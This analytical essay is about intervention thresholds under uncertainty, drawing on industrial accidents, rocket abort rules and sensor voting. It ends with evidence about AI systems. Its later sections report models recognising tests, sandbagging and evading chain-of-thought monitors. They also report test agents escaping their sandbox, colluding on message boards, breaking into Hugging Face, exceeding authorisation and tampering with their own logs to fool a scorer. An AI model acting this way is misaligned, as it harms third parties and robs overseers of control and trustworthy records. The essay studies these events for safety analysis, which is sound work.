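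The government extended the test a day at a time. Ships surveyed the rock and the water with seismic equipment and sonar, and remotely operated vehicles monitored the wellhead. Some gas bubbles and a distant seep caused alarm for a few days. The pressure kept rising slowly, to about 6,900 psi by early August. In *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* (2012), Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues report that the surveys and monitoring showed no leak. BP then filled the well with mud and cement.

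The scientists could stay calm about an uncertain reading because BP could reopen the valves. Closing the well also tested whether closing it was safe. A small release might give the crew at the tank a similar test.

Reopening the valves would have become less useful with time. Once leaking oil had broken through the sea floor, reopening them would have lowered the pressure but might not have closed the new channels, so the time limits were shorter for more worrying pressure readings. Reopening would also have let oil flow out of the well again. Hsieh estimated the flow just before the closure at about 52,600 barrels a day. At that rate, about a million barrels would have escaped over the 19 days until BP began pumping mud on August 3, although ships could have collected part of it.

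### Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off nearly all its electricity. The reactors had already shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long afterwards and melts if the water around it boils away. At Unit 1, the operators lost most of their instruments and could not tell whether water still covered the fuel.

That evening they got a water-level gauge working again. At about 9:20 p.m. it showed the water some 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later analyses suggest that the water had already dropped below the top of the fuel around 6 p.m., and that fuel damage began within about an hour.

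The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor with the pressure of a column of water in a side pipe, which was supposed to stay full. Heat from the reactor boiled water out of the side pipe, which shrank the difference between the two pressures, as would have happened if the reactor had been filling up. Repeating the reading could not reveal the fault, because once the side pipe had lost enough water, the gauge would have shown a safe level whether or not the fuel was covered. A safe reading therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

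Other instruments gave better evidence. Radiation in the reactor building rose during the evening. Shortly before midnight, workers found that the pressure in the containment, the steel vessel around the reactor, was above its design limit. Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, then ordered his staff to prepare to vent it. When the plant's owner, TEPCO, recalibrated the water gauge in May, it found the level more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel rods, which were only about 4 metres long.

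Workers used fire engines to pump fresh water towards the reactor from early on March 12, but the fresh water ran out that afternoon. The sea was the only large supply left. Salt would corrode the equipment and end any hope of using the reactor again. Yoshida ordered seawater anyway at about 2:54 p.m., but a hydrogen explosion in the building wrecked the hoses, and workers could not start pumping seawater until 7:04 p.m.

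A TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office then telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop pumping seawater, because the prime minister and his advisers had not finished discussing the risks. One of their concerns was that the seawater might help restart the chain reaction. Yoshida quietly told his staff to carry on, then announced over a video link to Tokyo that he was stopping. Japan's official investigations later confirmed that the pumping had continued.

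By then the fuel in Unit 1 had been breaking down for about a day, and the reactor that seawater would ruin was already beyond repair. The operators were weighing the loss of something they no longer had. In the tank example, venting costs 100 units whatever the tank contains, but seawater destroyed a valuable reactor only if the reactor was still sound. When an intervention does collateral harm only in the safe state, the intervention threshold falls from *C*/(*eL*) to

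*p* > *C* / (*eL* + *C*)

With the figures for the tank, this lowers the threshold only from 10.5% to 9.5%. If the collateral harm were half as large as the disaster, the same change would lower it from 53% to 34%. People reluctant to sacrifice an expensive machine should therefore ask what it will be worth if their fears are correct.

The wish to save the equipment had a clearer effect at Unit 3. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, workers there had prepared to use seawater on the morning of March 13. Yoshida switched to fresh water after a TEPCO employee called from the prime minister's office and passed on the view that it was too early for seawater. The fresh water ran out shortly after noon, and the flow stopped for nearly an hour while workers changed back to seawater.

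Everyone involved also overestimated how much of the pumped water reached the reactors. TEPCO reported in 2013 that some of the water from the fire engines had run off through side pipes. Using seawater earlier at Unit 1 would therefore have helped less than the volume pumped suggests, and by the first evening it was too late to prevent the initial damage. The false reading mattered most in those first hours, when people who thought the fuel was covered had less reason to look urgently for another way to cool it.

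Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. In 2015, researchers used cosmic-ray particles to image the inside of Unit 1 and found no large mass of fuel where the core had been.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in a reactor and then failed to close. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the valve the command to close. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

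A second instrument also misled them. The level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, was high, so they thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. In fact, water was escaping through the open valve, while steam forming elsewhere in the system kept the pressuriser level high. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve should have revealed the leak, but the operators were used to high readings there because the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident. A supervisor who had just arrived finally had the line closed with a backup valve.

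About half the core melted. The operators could not see it directly, and engineers learned how bad the damage was only in 1982, when they lowered a camera into the reactor and found a large empty space at the top of the core. The cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.

Here too, a warning had not reached the operators. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, had urged the company to tell operators not to do this. The company had still not sent the instructions when the accident happened thirteen months later.

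### Different errors, and what they have in common

| | Signal | Another explanation for the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Palestine | A long release of gas with no fire nearby | Heat left from the fire, or a damaged relief device | Acted on a false alarm |
| Macondo | Pressure lower than expected | A depleted reservoir | Avoided a false alarm |
| Fukushima, Unit 1 | Gauge showing water above the fuel | Water missing from the side pipe | Missed the danger |
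| Three Mile Island | Light out, pressuriser level high | Valve stuck open, steam in the system | Missed the danger |

Neither greater boldness nor greater caution is a good general lesson to draw from these accidents. A rule requiring stronger evidence before any drastic step would have helped at East Palestine but done harm at Fukushima, and a rule to act early would have had the opposite effect at each.

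In all four cases, people had to assume how a signal was related to the hidden state, and the emergency had made that assumption doubtful. The water gauge was accurate as long as its side pipe was full, and the light at Three Mile Island was reliable as long as the valve responded to commands. It helps to ask what the instrument would show if the system were in the opposite state. If the reading would be much the same, the crew need a different kind of measurement. The crews could have used the temperature of the pipe at Three Mile Island or the radiation in the building at Fukushima, neither of which depended on the faulty signal.

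Macondo went better partly because the people who disagreed had the same pressure data, so Hsieh could test the leak theory himself instead of relying on someone else's conclusion. At East Palestine the decision-maker had minutes to consider a recommendation from people who had already settled on it. The weakness at Fukushima was that people in Tokyo who knew less about the reactors than Yoshida could interrupt him by phone. His defiance kept the water flowing, but it depended on deceiving his superiors, which would have been dangerous if he had been the one who was wrong.

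These four cases are famous accidents with long investigations, chosen because the hidden state mattered in each, so they don't show how often people make each kind of error. Even if one of four randomly chosen emergencies had involved a needless intervention, the true share of needless interventions could be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. Four famous accidents are even weaker evidence, because an emergency that a crew handles well seldom attracts a national inquiry.

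Hindsight makes the correct interpretation look more obvious than it was. Investigators at East Palestine knew that no car had burst before the burn, and anyone reading about Macondo knows that the casing held. If the casing had been leaking, people might now call the extensions of the test reckless and Hsieh's model an excuse for ignoring a low reading. As with the tank, a single needless burn does not show that the policy behind it was bad.

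Judging such a policy would require records of ordinary cases, including burns that were clearly needed and cars that crews left alone without harm. ABC News' *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe* reports that until recently first responders did not have access to earlier reports on vent and burns.

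## Rules fixed in advance, and decisions shared by several people

An emergency is a bad time to choose an intervention threshold. The choice depends on estimates of harm and effectiveness that may take days to gather, and the fire chief at East Palestine had 13 minutes to decide. By then people also know who will bear the loss under each option, and they can argue for whatever threshold suits them. They can also easily fit the threshold to a reading they have already seen. A crew that dreads venting may decide that a 14% chance of danger is too low to justify it, and might have decided the same at 20%.

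People can avoid much of this by fixing a rule beforehand. The threshold is a degree of belief, which no instrument displays, so the rule has to translate it into something the crew can observe. For the tank, the plant's engineers might write that after an alarm the crew must check the second instrument, and vent if it reads positive. The engineers have already worked out what each reading would mean, so the crew need not calculate anything. The neighbours can learn the rule too, and an inquiry can later check whether the crew followed it.

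Following a rule also means following any mistakes in it. Keeping strictly to the preset pressure limits could have led BP to reopen the Macondo well even though the well was sound.

### Ending a rocket's flight

Few fields have worked out such rules in as much detail as rocketry. A rocket that veers off course can carry tonnes of fuel into a town, and people on the ground may not know why. Operators therefore often fit rockets with a means of *flight abort*, which protects the public by ending the flight early, usually by stopping the engines or blowing the vehicle apart. The binding US rules are in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains one accepted way to follow them. These rules have governed all US launch licensing since March 2026, according to FAA (2026).

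Whether a rocket needs an abort system depends on its *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of casualties among the public if a given failure happens. An operator must be able to abort if this number would exceed 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure, unless the rocket has a proven record. Above 0.01, the abort system must meet a stricter standard, and the operator may then assume that it works 99.9% of the time. The measure doesn't depend on the probability of the failure, which helps with a new rocket whose failure rate is unknown.

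The FAA's *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* describes how information reaches the officer who decides whether to end a rocket's flight. Radar and the rocket's own instruments send its position and speed to computers on the ground. The computers show the officer a map with destruct lines, which the operator draws before launch, and the *instantaneous impact point*, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If the impact point crosses a destruct line, the officer must end the flight.

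The lines have to allow for delay. Suppose the impact point is moving towards a town at 2 km a second, and it takes 3 seconds to notice the crossing and stop the engines. The line must then be more than 6 km from the town, plus the distance debris could scatter. The FAA notes that the officer usually accounts for most of the delay, and tends to take longer if the rocket looked normal until it failed. It wants operators to base their estimates of the delay on how officers respond to simulated failures.

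An abort does harm of its own, because debris has to land somewhere. The rules therefore forbid limits that would make an abort more dangerous to the public than letting the rocket fly on. The FAA also advises operators to set the limit where an abort would do the least harm, rather than at the last point where an abort would be acceptable.

The rules let a rocket continue off its planned path if the new path would have been safe enough to approve as a plan. They allow this because a rocket with a software input error may otherwise work normally. The FAA's example of such an error is an Ariane 5 that took off in the wrong direction in January 2018.

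Some limits work as gates. Before a rocket flies over a continent, the operator checks quantities such as tank pressure, thrust and rotation, and lets it continue only if they are within ranges fixed before launch. Operators typically widen these ranges by 20% to allow for uncertainty. They can justify an abort on weaker evidence of trouble just before the crossing than earlier in the flight, because a failure would soon do more harm, while an abort over the sea still does little damage.

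The rules also require the operator to abort before the abort system stops working. If a rocket is about to shake harder than the system can withstand, and could later cross a limit, the operator must end the flight while that is still possible. The tank crew would have a similar reason to vent early if foam were slowly blocking the valve.

Operators often switch off the abort system shortly before a rocket reaches orbit, because an accidental abort could leave debris there. The rules allow this if the rocket is healthy, no especially risky step remains, and an abort would no longer materially reduce the danger. The FAA counts a reduction as material only if it at least halves the danger.

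### Losing track of the rocket

If all the tracking data stop, the officer cannot tell whether to act. The rocket may be healthy with a failed sensor, it may have broken up, in which case an abort would achieve nothing, or it may be heading for a town. The FAA's solution is a countdown that starts when the data stop. If it reaches zero before the data return, the officer or an automatic system ends the flight.

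The operator works out the permitted time before launch:

1. Simulate many failures, starting from points on the rocket's normal path.
2. Discard those in which the rocket breaks up before it reaches a boundary, such as a destruct line.
3. For each of the others, measure the time from the failure to the boundary.
4. Group these times by when in the flight the failure began, and take the shortest in each group.

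Suppose four simulated failures begin 60 seconds after launch. In one, the rocket breaks up after 3 seconds. In the others, it reaches the boundary after 9.4, 12.1 and 15.8 seconds. The permitted time at that point in the flight is 9 seconds, which is the shortest time to the boundary, rounded down as operators usually do.

The operator then compares this figure with harmless gaps in the data, such as the time a GPS receiver needs to find its signal again. The FAA wants the countdown to be long enough that the data returns before it ends in 99% of such cases. If harmless gaps can last 12 seconds, a 9-second limit would destroy healthy rockets, so the operator has to refine the calculation, move the lines or change the mission.

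A longer loss of data is stronger evidence of danger. Suppose that 1% of data losses happen because the rocket has gone off course, and that in those cases the data never return. Suppose also that the other losses are harmless and that 99% of them end within 4 seconds. The chance that the rocket is off course is then 1% when the data stop, but about 50% if they haven't returned after 4 seconds.

The permitted time also depends on where the rocket was when the data stopped. If it had left its normal path but could still complete a useful mission, the simplest option is to allow only the time the signal normally takes to return, a second or less. If no useful mission was possible, the flight should end immediately, unless debris would fall on a populated area. If the rocket was flying over people as planned, the permitted time lasts until a healthy rocket would have left the area, plus a few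 seconds.

Some automatic systems can't detect which of these cases applies. The operator must then assume that the rocket was already at a destruct line, and allow only the shortest time it could take to reach a populated area from there. This is worst-case reasoning, as in maximin, but the operator can do it months before the launch. If the permitted time is too short, the operator can still move the lines away from the populated area.

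Computers on board can apply all these rules without waiting for an officer, which removes the longest delay. They cannot apply a rule that depends on judgement, such as one that tells an officer to abort if the rocket is "obviously erratic". The FAA considers that rule an important safeguard against unforeseen failures, but does not let operators rely on it for foreseeable ones. It regards numerical rules as far more reliable for protecting the public and avoiding needless aborts. Removing the officer therefore makes decisions faster and more consistent, but it also removes someone who might notice a kind of failure the rules left out.

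### Voting among sensors

Chemical plants and refineries have automatic systems that shut down a process when instruments detect danger. If a single sensor controls the shutdown, one broken sensor can stop a safe plant or leave a dangerous one running. Engineers therefore often install three sensors, usually with a *two-out-of-three* voting rule that shuts down the process when at least two of them signal danger.

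Suppose each of three sensors detects 80% of dangerous states and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, a system that acts on any one alarm detects 99.2% of dangerous states (1 − 0.2³) but acts in 14.3% of safe ones (1 − 0.95³). A system that requires two of the three alarms detects 89.6% of dangerous states and acts in 0.7% of safe ones.

In the tank example, where 2% of tanks are dangerous, the average harm is 17.1 units if the crew vent on any one alarm, 5.5 if they wait for two, 11.3 if they wait for all three, and 20 if they never vent. Waiting for two alarms does so well partly because one alarm and two silent sensors are together slight evidence of safety, lowering the crew's estimated probability of danger from 2% to 1.4%. Venting on any one alarm becomes the best of these rules only if the crew's initial estimate is above about 14%.

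These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose each sensor has the same error rates as before, but a blocked pipe hides the danger from all three in 10% of dangerous tanks, and an electrical fault sets off all three in 2% of safe ones.

| Alarms needed to act | Danger detected, separate faults | False alarms, separate faults | Danger detected, some shared faults | False alarms, some shared faults |
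|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 86.9% | 2.3% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 63.2% | 2.0% |

The shared faults triple the false alarms under the two-out-of-three rule. Under the any-one rule, they raise the share of dangerous tanks that the system misses from 0.8% to 10.1%. More sensors on the same pipe would not help much, because no number of them could detect more than 90% of dangerous tanks. Adding a different kind of sensor, like the radiation monitors at Fukushima, would help more.

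The owners also have to decide in advance what to do while one sensor is under repair. If they require the remaining two to agree, the system detects only 64% of dangerous states. If they let either one trigger a shutdown, it detects 96%, but the false alarm rate rises to almost 10%.

### When any one person can act

If several people can each open the valve, whoever is most alarmed decides for all of them, just as a single sensor does under the any-one rule. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (working paper 2013, journal article 2016), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas consider people who care only about the common good and can each start an initiative that would affect all the others. If each relies on their own judgement, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should.

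This can happen even when nobody is selfish or reckless. Everyone's estimate of the benefit contains some error, and the person with the largest overestimate is the most likely to act. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Suppose ten engineers can each vent a safe tank, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If their errors are independent, the chance that someone vents it is about 40%. If two must agree, it falls to about 9%, and if three must agree, to about 1%. As with the sensors, agreement protects less if all ten rely on the same faulty gauge.

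Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which would discourage people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralists curse* lists three ways to apply it. The group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, its members can talk before anyone acts, or each can defer to what the others believe or do. An engineer who sees signs of danger has good reason to defer if two equally competent colleagues have checked the same tank and found none. But their inaction is evidence only if they have looked. Discussion helps less if the first speaker persuades the others before they have formed their own views.

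A person who cannot consult anyone can demand stronger evidence before acting. To keep the overall chance of a wrongful venting at 5%, each of the ten engineers could make that mistake only about 0.5% of the time.

The opposite danger arises when any one person can block an act. If ten people each have a veto, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly using it, they will block a needed venting about 40% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. At Fukushima, the superintendent secretly disobeyed an order to stop pumping seawater into a reactor. Under a strict rule of conformity, he would have obeyed. But history is a biased test, because people are more likely to celebrate a lone dissenter who was right than to record the many who rightly gave way.

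Getting agreement also takes time. If a dangerous tank has a 10% chance of bursting each minute, it has a 41% chance of bursting during a five-minute search for a second engineer. A rule that requires two people to agree should therefore state who may decide alone if the second cannot come in time.

The number of people who must agree should depend on how much harm the act does and whether anyone can undo it. The plant can let any worker start spraying the tank with water, since needless spraying does little harm and anyone can stop it. Venting does more harm and can't be undone, so it should require two people to agree. If a second engineer is always on duty, this may add only seconds.

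### The false warning of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command. He told his superiors that this one was false, although he was not sure, and in later interviews he put the odds at about even. No missiles came. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

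Petrov said he doubted the warning because he had learned to expect far more than five missiles in a real attack, he did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the first reason was. Suppose the chance of an attack on any one night was 1 in 10,000, and the system gave a false warning one night in 1,000. Even if the system detected every real attack, the chance that a warning was real would be only about 9%. If only one attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false warnings usually showed just a few, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

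Most of Petrov's reasons for overruling the preset procedure could have been part of it, although people often cite him as proof that a human should be free to overrule one. The procedure could have required confirmation from radar, just as a two-out-of-three rule requires a second sensor, or a separate check on any attack of an implausible size. His general distrust of a new machine would have been hard to write into any rule. It's unclear what would have happened if he had reported the attack as real, because people above him would still have had to decide whether to launch.

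Human discretion can also make things worse. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread an instrument and cut back the emergency cooling. Petrov guessed right, but waiting was also safer than retaliating. Retaliation would not have stopped missiles already in flight, and nobody could have recalled a missile launched in reply to a false warning. If the attack had been real, Soviet submarines could still have retaliated later. Letting one person delay an irreversible act is therefore safer than letting one person carry it out, provided that the delay does not itself cause the disaster, as the reduced cooling did at Three Mile Island.

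### Who may change the rule

Preset rules need revision as people learn more, and the rules for rockets are changing. In November 2026 the FAA proposed clarifying when an operator must abort. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that another proposal would let operators switch the abort system off and back on during some phases of a mission. According to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the public had until December 9 to comment, and a wider overhaul will follow in 2027.

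The US government wants at least 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, compared with 178 launches last year, according to CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX*. The eCFR limits the risk to the general public on the ground and at sea to an average of 0.0001 casualties for each launch and the same for each re-entry. If every flight ran the maximum risk, 178 flights would cause an average of 0.018 casualties a year and 1,000 would cause 0.1. At the 10,000 a year that the FAA expects by 2035, the average would be one. A limit that is reasonable for each flight may therefore need to become stricter as flights multiply, even though operators will usually ask for a looser one.

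Whatever the FAA decides, a launch company cannot loosen the federal rules by itself, but a company can loosen its own voluntary commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities and committed the company to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

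A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on, and may leave the least careful of them in the lead. This means pausing is less effective than the original policy assumed. In the threshold formula, with the tank's figures for harm, a fall in effectiveness from 95% to 20% would raise the threshold from 10.5% to 50%.

But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well, and it could have made the pause conditional on their behaviour from the start. It also stood to lose business by pausing when it decided that a pause would achieve too little. That decision may have been right, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something new or has found its promise too expensive. A commitment fixed in advance is supposed to spare them from having to guess. The new condition makes it even harder to tell, because people can disagree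 about what counts as a significant lead.

Anthropic did make the change openly, and its policy had always allowed for amendments. A stronger commitment could require an outside body's consent to amendments, or a delay of several months before any weakening took effect, so that the company could not drop the rule just as it was about to apply. A mistaken rule would also stay in force for longer. The tank's owners could reduce that drawback by letting engineers revise the venting rule at any time except while an alarm is sounding. During an alarm, they could still allow changes that keep a safe and reversible option open, like the day-by-day extensions of the test at Macondo.

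## What can be known about the inside of an AI system

A rule fixed in advance needs a trigger that people can observe. An industrial plant can tie its rule to a pressure gauge, but no instrument shows whether an AI system is dangerous. The system's developer can read every number in its weights, but nobody can yet work out from those numbers how the system will behave. Training software, rather than an engineer, set the numbers by adjusting them until the model's answers scored well, and models with quite different tendencies can earn the same scores.

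People deciding whether to stop an AI system would want to know its aims (the results that training has led it to pursue) and what it will do when nobody is watching. They would also want to know where its copies and credentials are, which its weights do not contain. If an AI agent has stored a password on another company's server, only a search of that server will reveal it. Evidence on these questions comes from tests of the system's behaviour, the reasoning it writes down, research into its internal workings and logs of its activity.

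### Tests that the system may recognise

In a behavioural test, researchers put a system in a situation where it could misbehave and watch what it does. Suppose safe systems always pass, and the researchers initially think a system is 10% likely to be dangerous. If half of dangerous systems fail the test, a pass lowers that estimate to about 5%. If only 5% fail, because most of the others recognise the test and behave well until it is over, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%.

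Repeating the test helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of catching a dangerous system. In the table's first case, each test has an independent 50% chance of catching any dangerous system. In the second, 90% of dangerous systems recognise and pass every test, and the other 10% fail half the time.

| Tests passed | Belief if each test catches half | Belief if 90% recognise every test |
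|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 9.1% |

Repeated readings of the faulty water gauge at Fukushima were uninformative for a similar reason. Unlike a reactor, however, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested, and the abilities that would make it more dangerous could also help it do so. Passing a test may therefore become weaker evidence of safety as the possible harm grows.

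Models' awareness of being tested has already complicated test results. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test, then trained the models to reason about a written set of principles against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably in a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

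A failed test can also mislead. Suppose 5% of safe systems fail because researchers set up the test incorrectly. If half of dangerous systems fail, a failure raises the estimated probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 53%. If only 5% of dangerous systems fail, the estimate stays at 10% after a failure, because safe and dangerous systems fail equally often.

Researchers can make tests more realistic or watch the system in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. But a dangerous system that misbehaves in ordinary use does real damage, so this evidence may come too late.

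### Written reasoning

Many AI models write a *chain of thought*, working text that comes before an answer or action. It can help explain an ambiguous act. If an agent opens a forbidden file, for example, the text may suggest that the agent misread its instructions, or it may state that the agent knows the file is off limits and will open it anyway. Automated monitors can read these texts and alert staff to signs of cheating or sabotage.

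Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and takes this as a hint that the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

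The decrease in monitorability seems large. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI calling it "substantial". Forkast reports that the model scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. The findings are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI considers Astra the better-behaved model.

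That may be right, but fewer flags could also mean that the monitors miss more. If they caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Astra also did better on other tests, but it may have recognised some of them as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company amended six days after the release, now warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

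Later models may be even harder to monitor. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times, so more of the work can happen without any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard. A company acting alone has a weak incentive to keep reasoning readable, because it gains efficiency by adopting the new design while everyone shares the added risk.

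### Interpretability

*Interpretability* researchers study the calculations inside a model directly, looking for patterns that correspond to concepts such as deception or being tested. Their methods could help check the model's written reasoning, since they do not depend on what the model writes.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model messages and read its replies, without seeing its weights or training data. The result is a good argument for giving investigators full access, but it does not show that interpretability alone would have been enough, because the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour.

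The researchers in that experiment knew the right answer because they had planted the objective themselves. Nobody has a large collection of AI systems that became dangerous on their own, so nobody can measure how often these methods miss one. If interpretability researchers find nothing alarming, that is a reason to be somewhat less worried, but there is little basis for saying by how much.

### Activity logs

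Logs record what a system did, such as the commands it ran, the files it changed and the computers it contacted. They are the best evidence of where its copies and credentials might be, and they remain useful when the system's written reasoning is incomplete. But someone has to notice the important entries among millions, and an agent that gains enough control over a computer may be able to alter the logs on it. Logs also reveal little about why an agent acted. OpenAI encountered all these problems in the summer of 2026.

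### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

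The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they all used the same server to download software.

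There had been warnings. In May, during training, agents that could not complete their tasks began leaving notes for one another on such a server, and some used it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

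The server failed on July 4, and responders discovered the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. They replaced the server and blocked the routes they knew about. The leaders of the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

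By July 8, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 joined the main message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running their own commands on its servers.

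About 700 agents took part in the attack. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They also copied private code, data and more credentials. Many stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and concerned their activity on OpenAI's servers. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Nine days after the first break-in, the two companies realised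 they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI had the agents' records and Hugging Face had evidence of the damage, but neither had known what the other's information meant.

OpenAI stopped the test, blocked new runs and reduced the test machines' network access. It deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected servers. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and secured the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and others derived from it, the first of several pauses that the next section describes.

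On July 29, staff found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut it down. OpenAI had missed this copy while searching for copies of its model, and does not suggest that the agents had hidden it. Deleting the first model would not have removed the danger from leftover credentials either. On July 19, agents running a different model had found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the software server.

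### What investigators inferred about motive

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI concluded that they were cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk's team used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Nearly all of the agents mentioned the scorer, and most also mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%.

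Many agents could already calculate their flags without breaking into the target program. They did not rely on this method because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and reject a shortcut. The agents attacked another company partly to learn how to fool that check, but according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set one up.

The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back or limited what they did. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

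At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small ways. They seem to have wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two reports refer to different records, and people who rely on these logs need to know which account is correct.

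In the outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model used to judge related models may also share their faults. The dates and the number of messages are fairly reliable, but the percentages for motives are rough.

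### Faulty tests or dangerous dispositions

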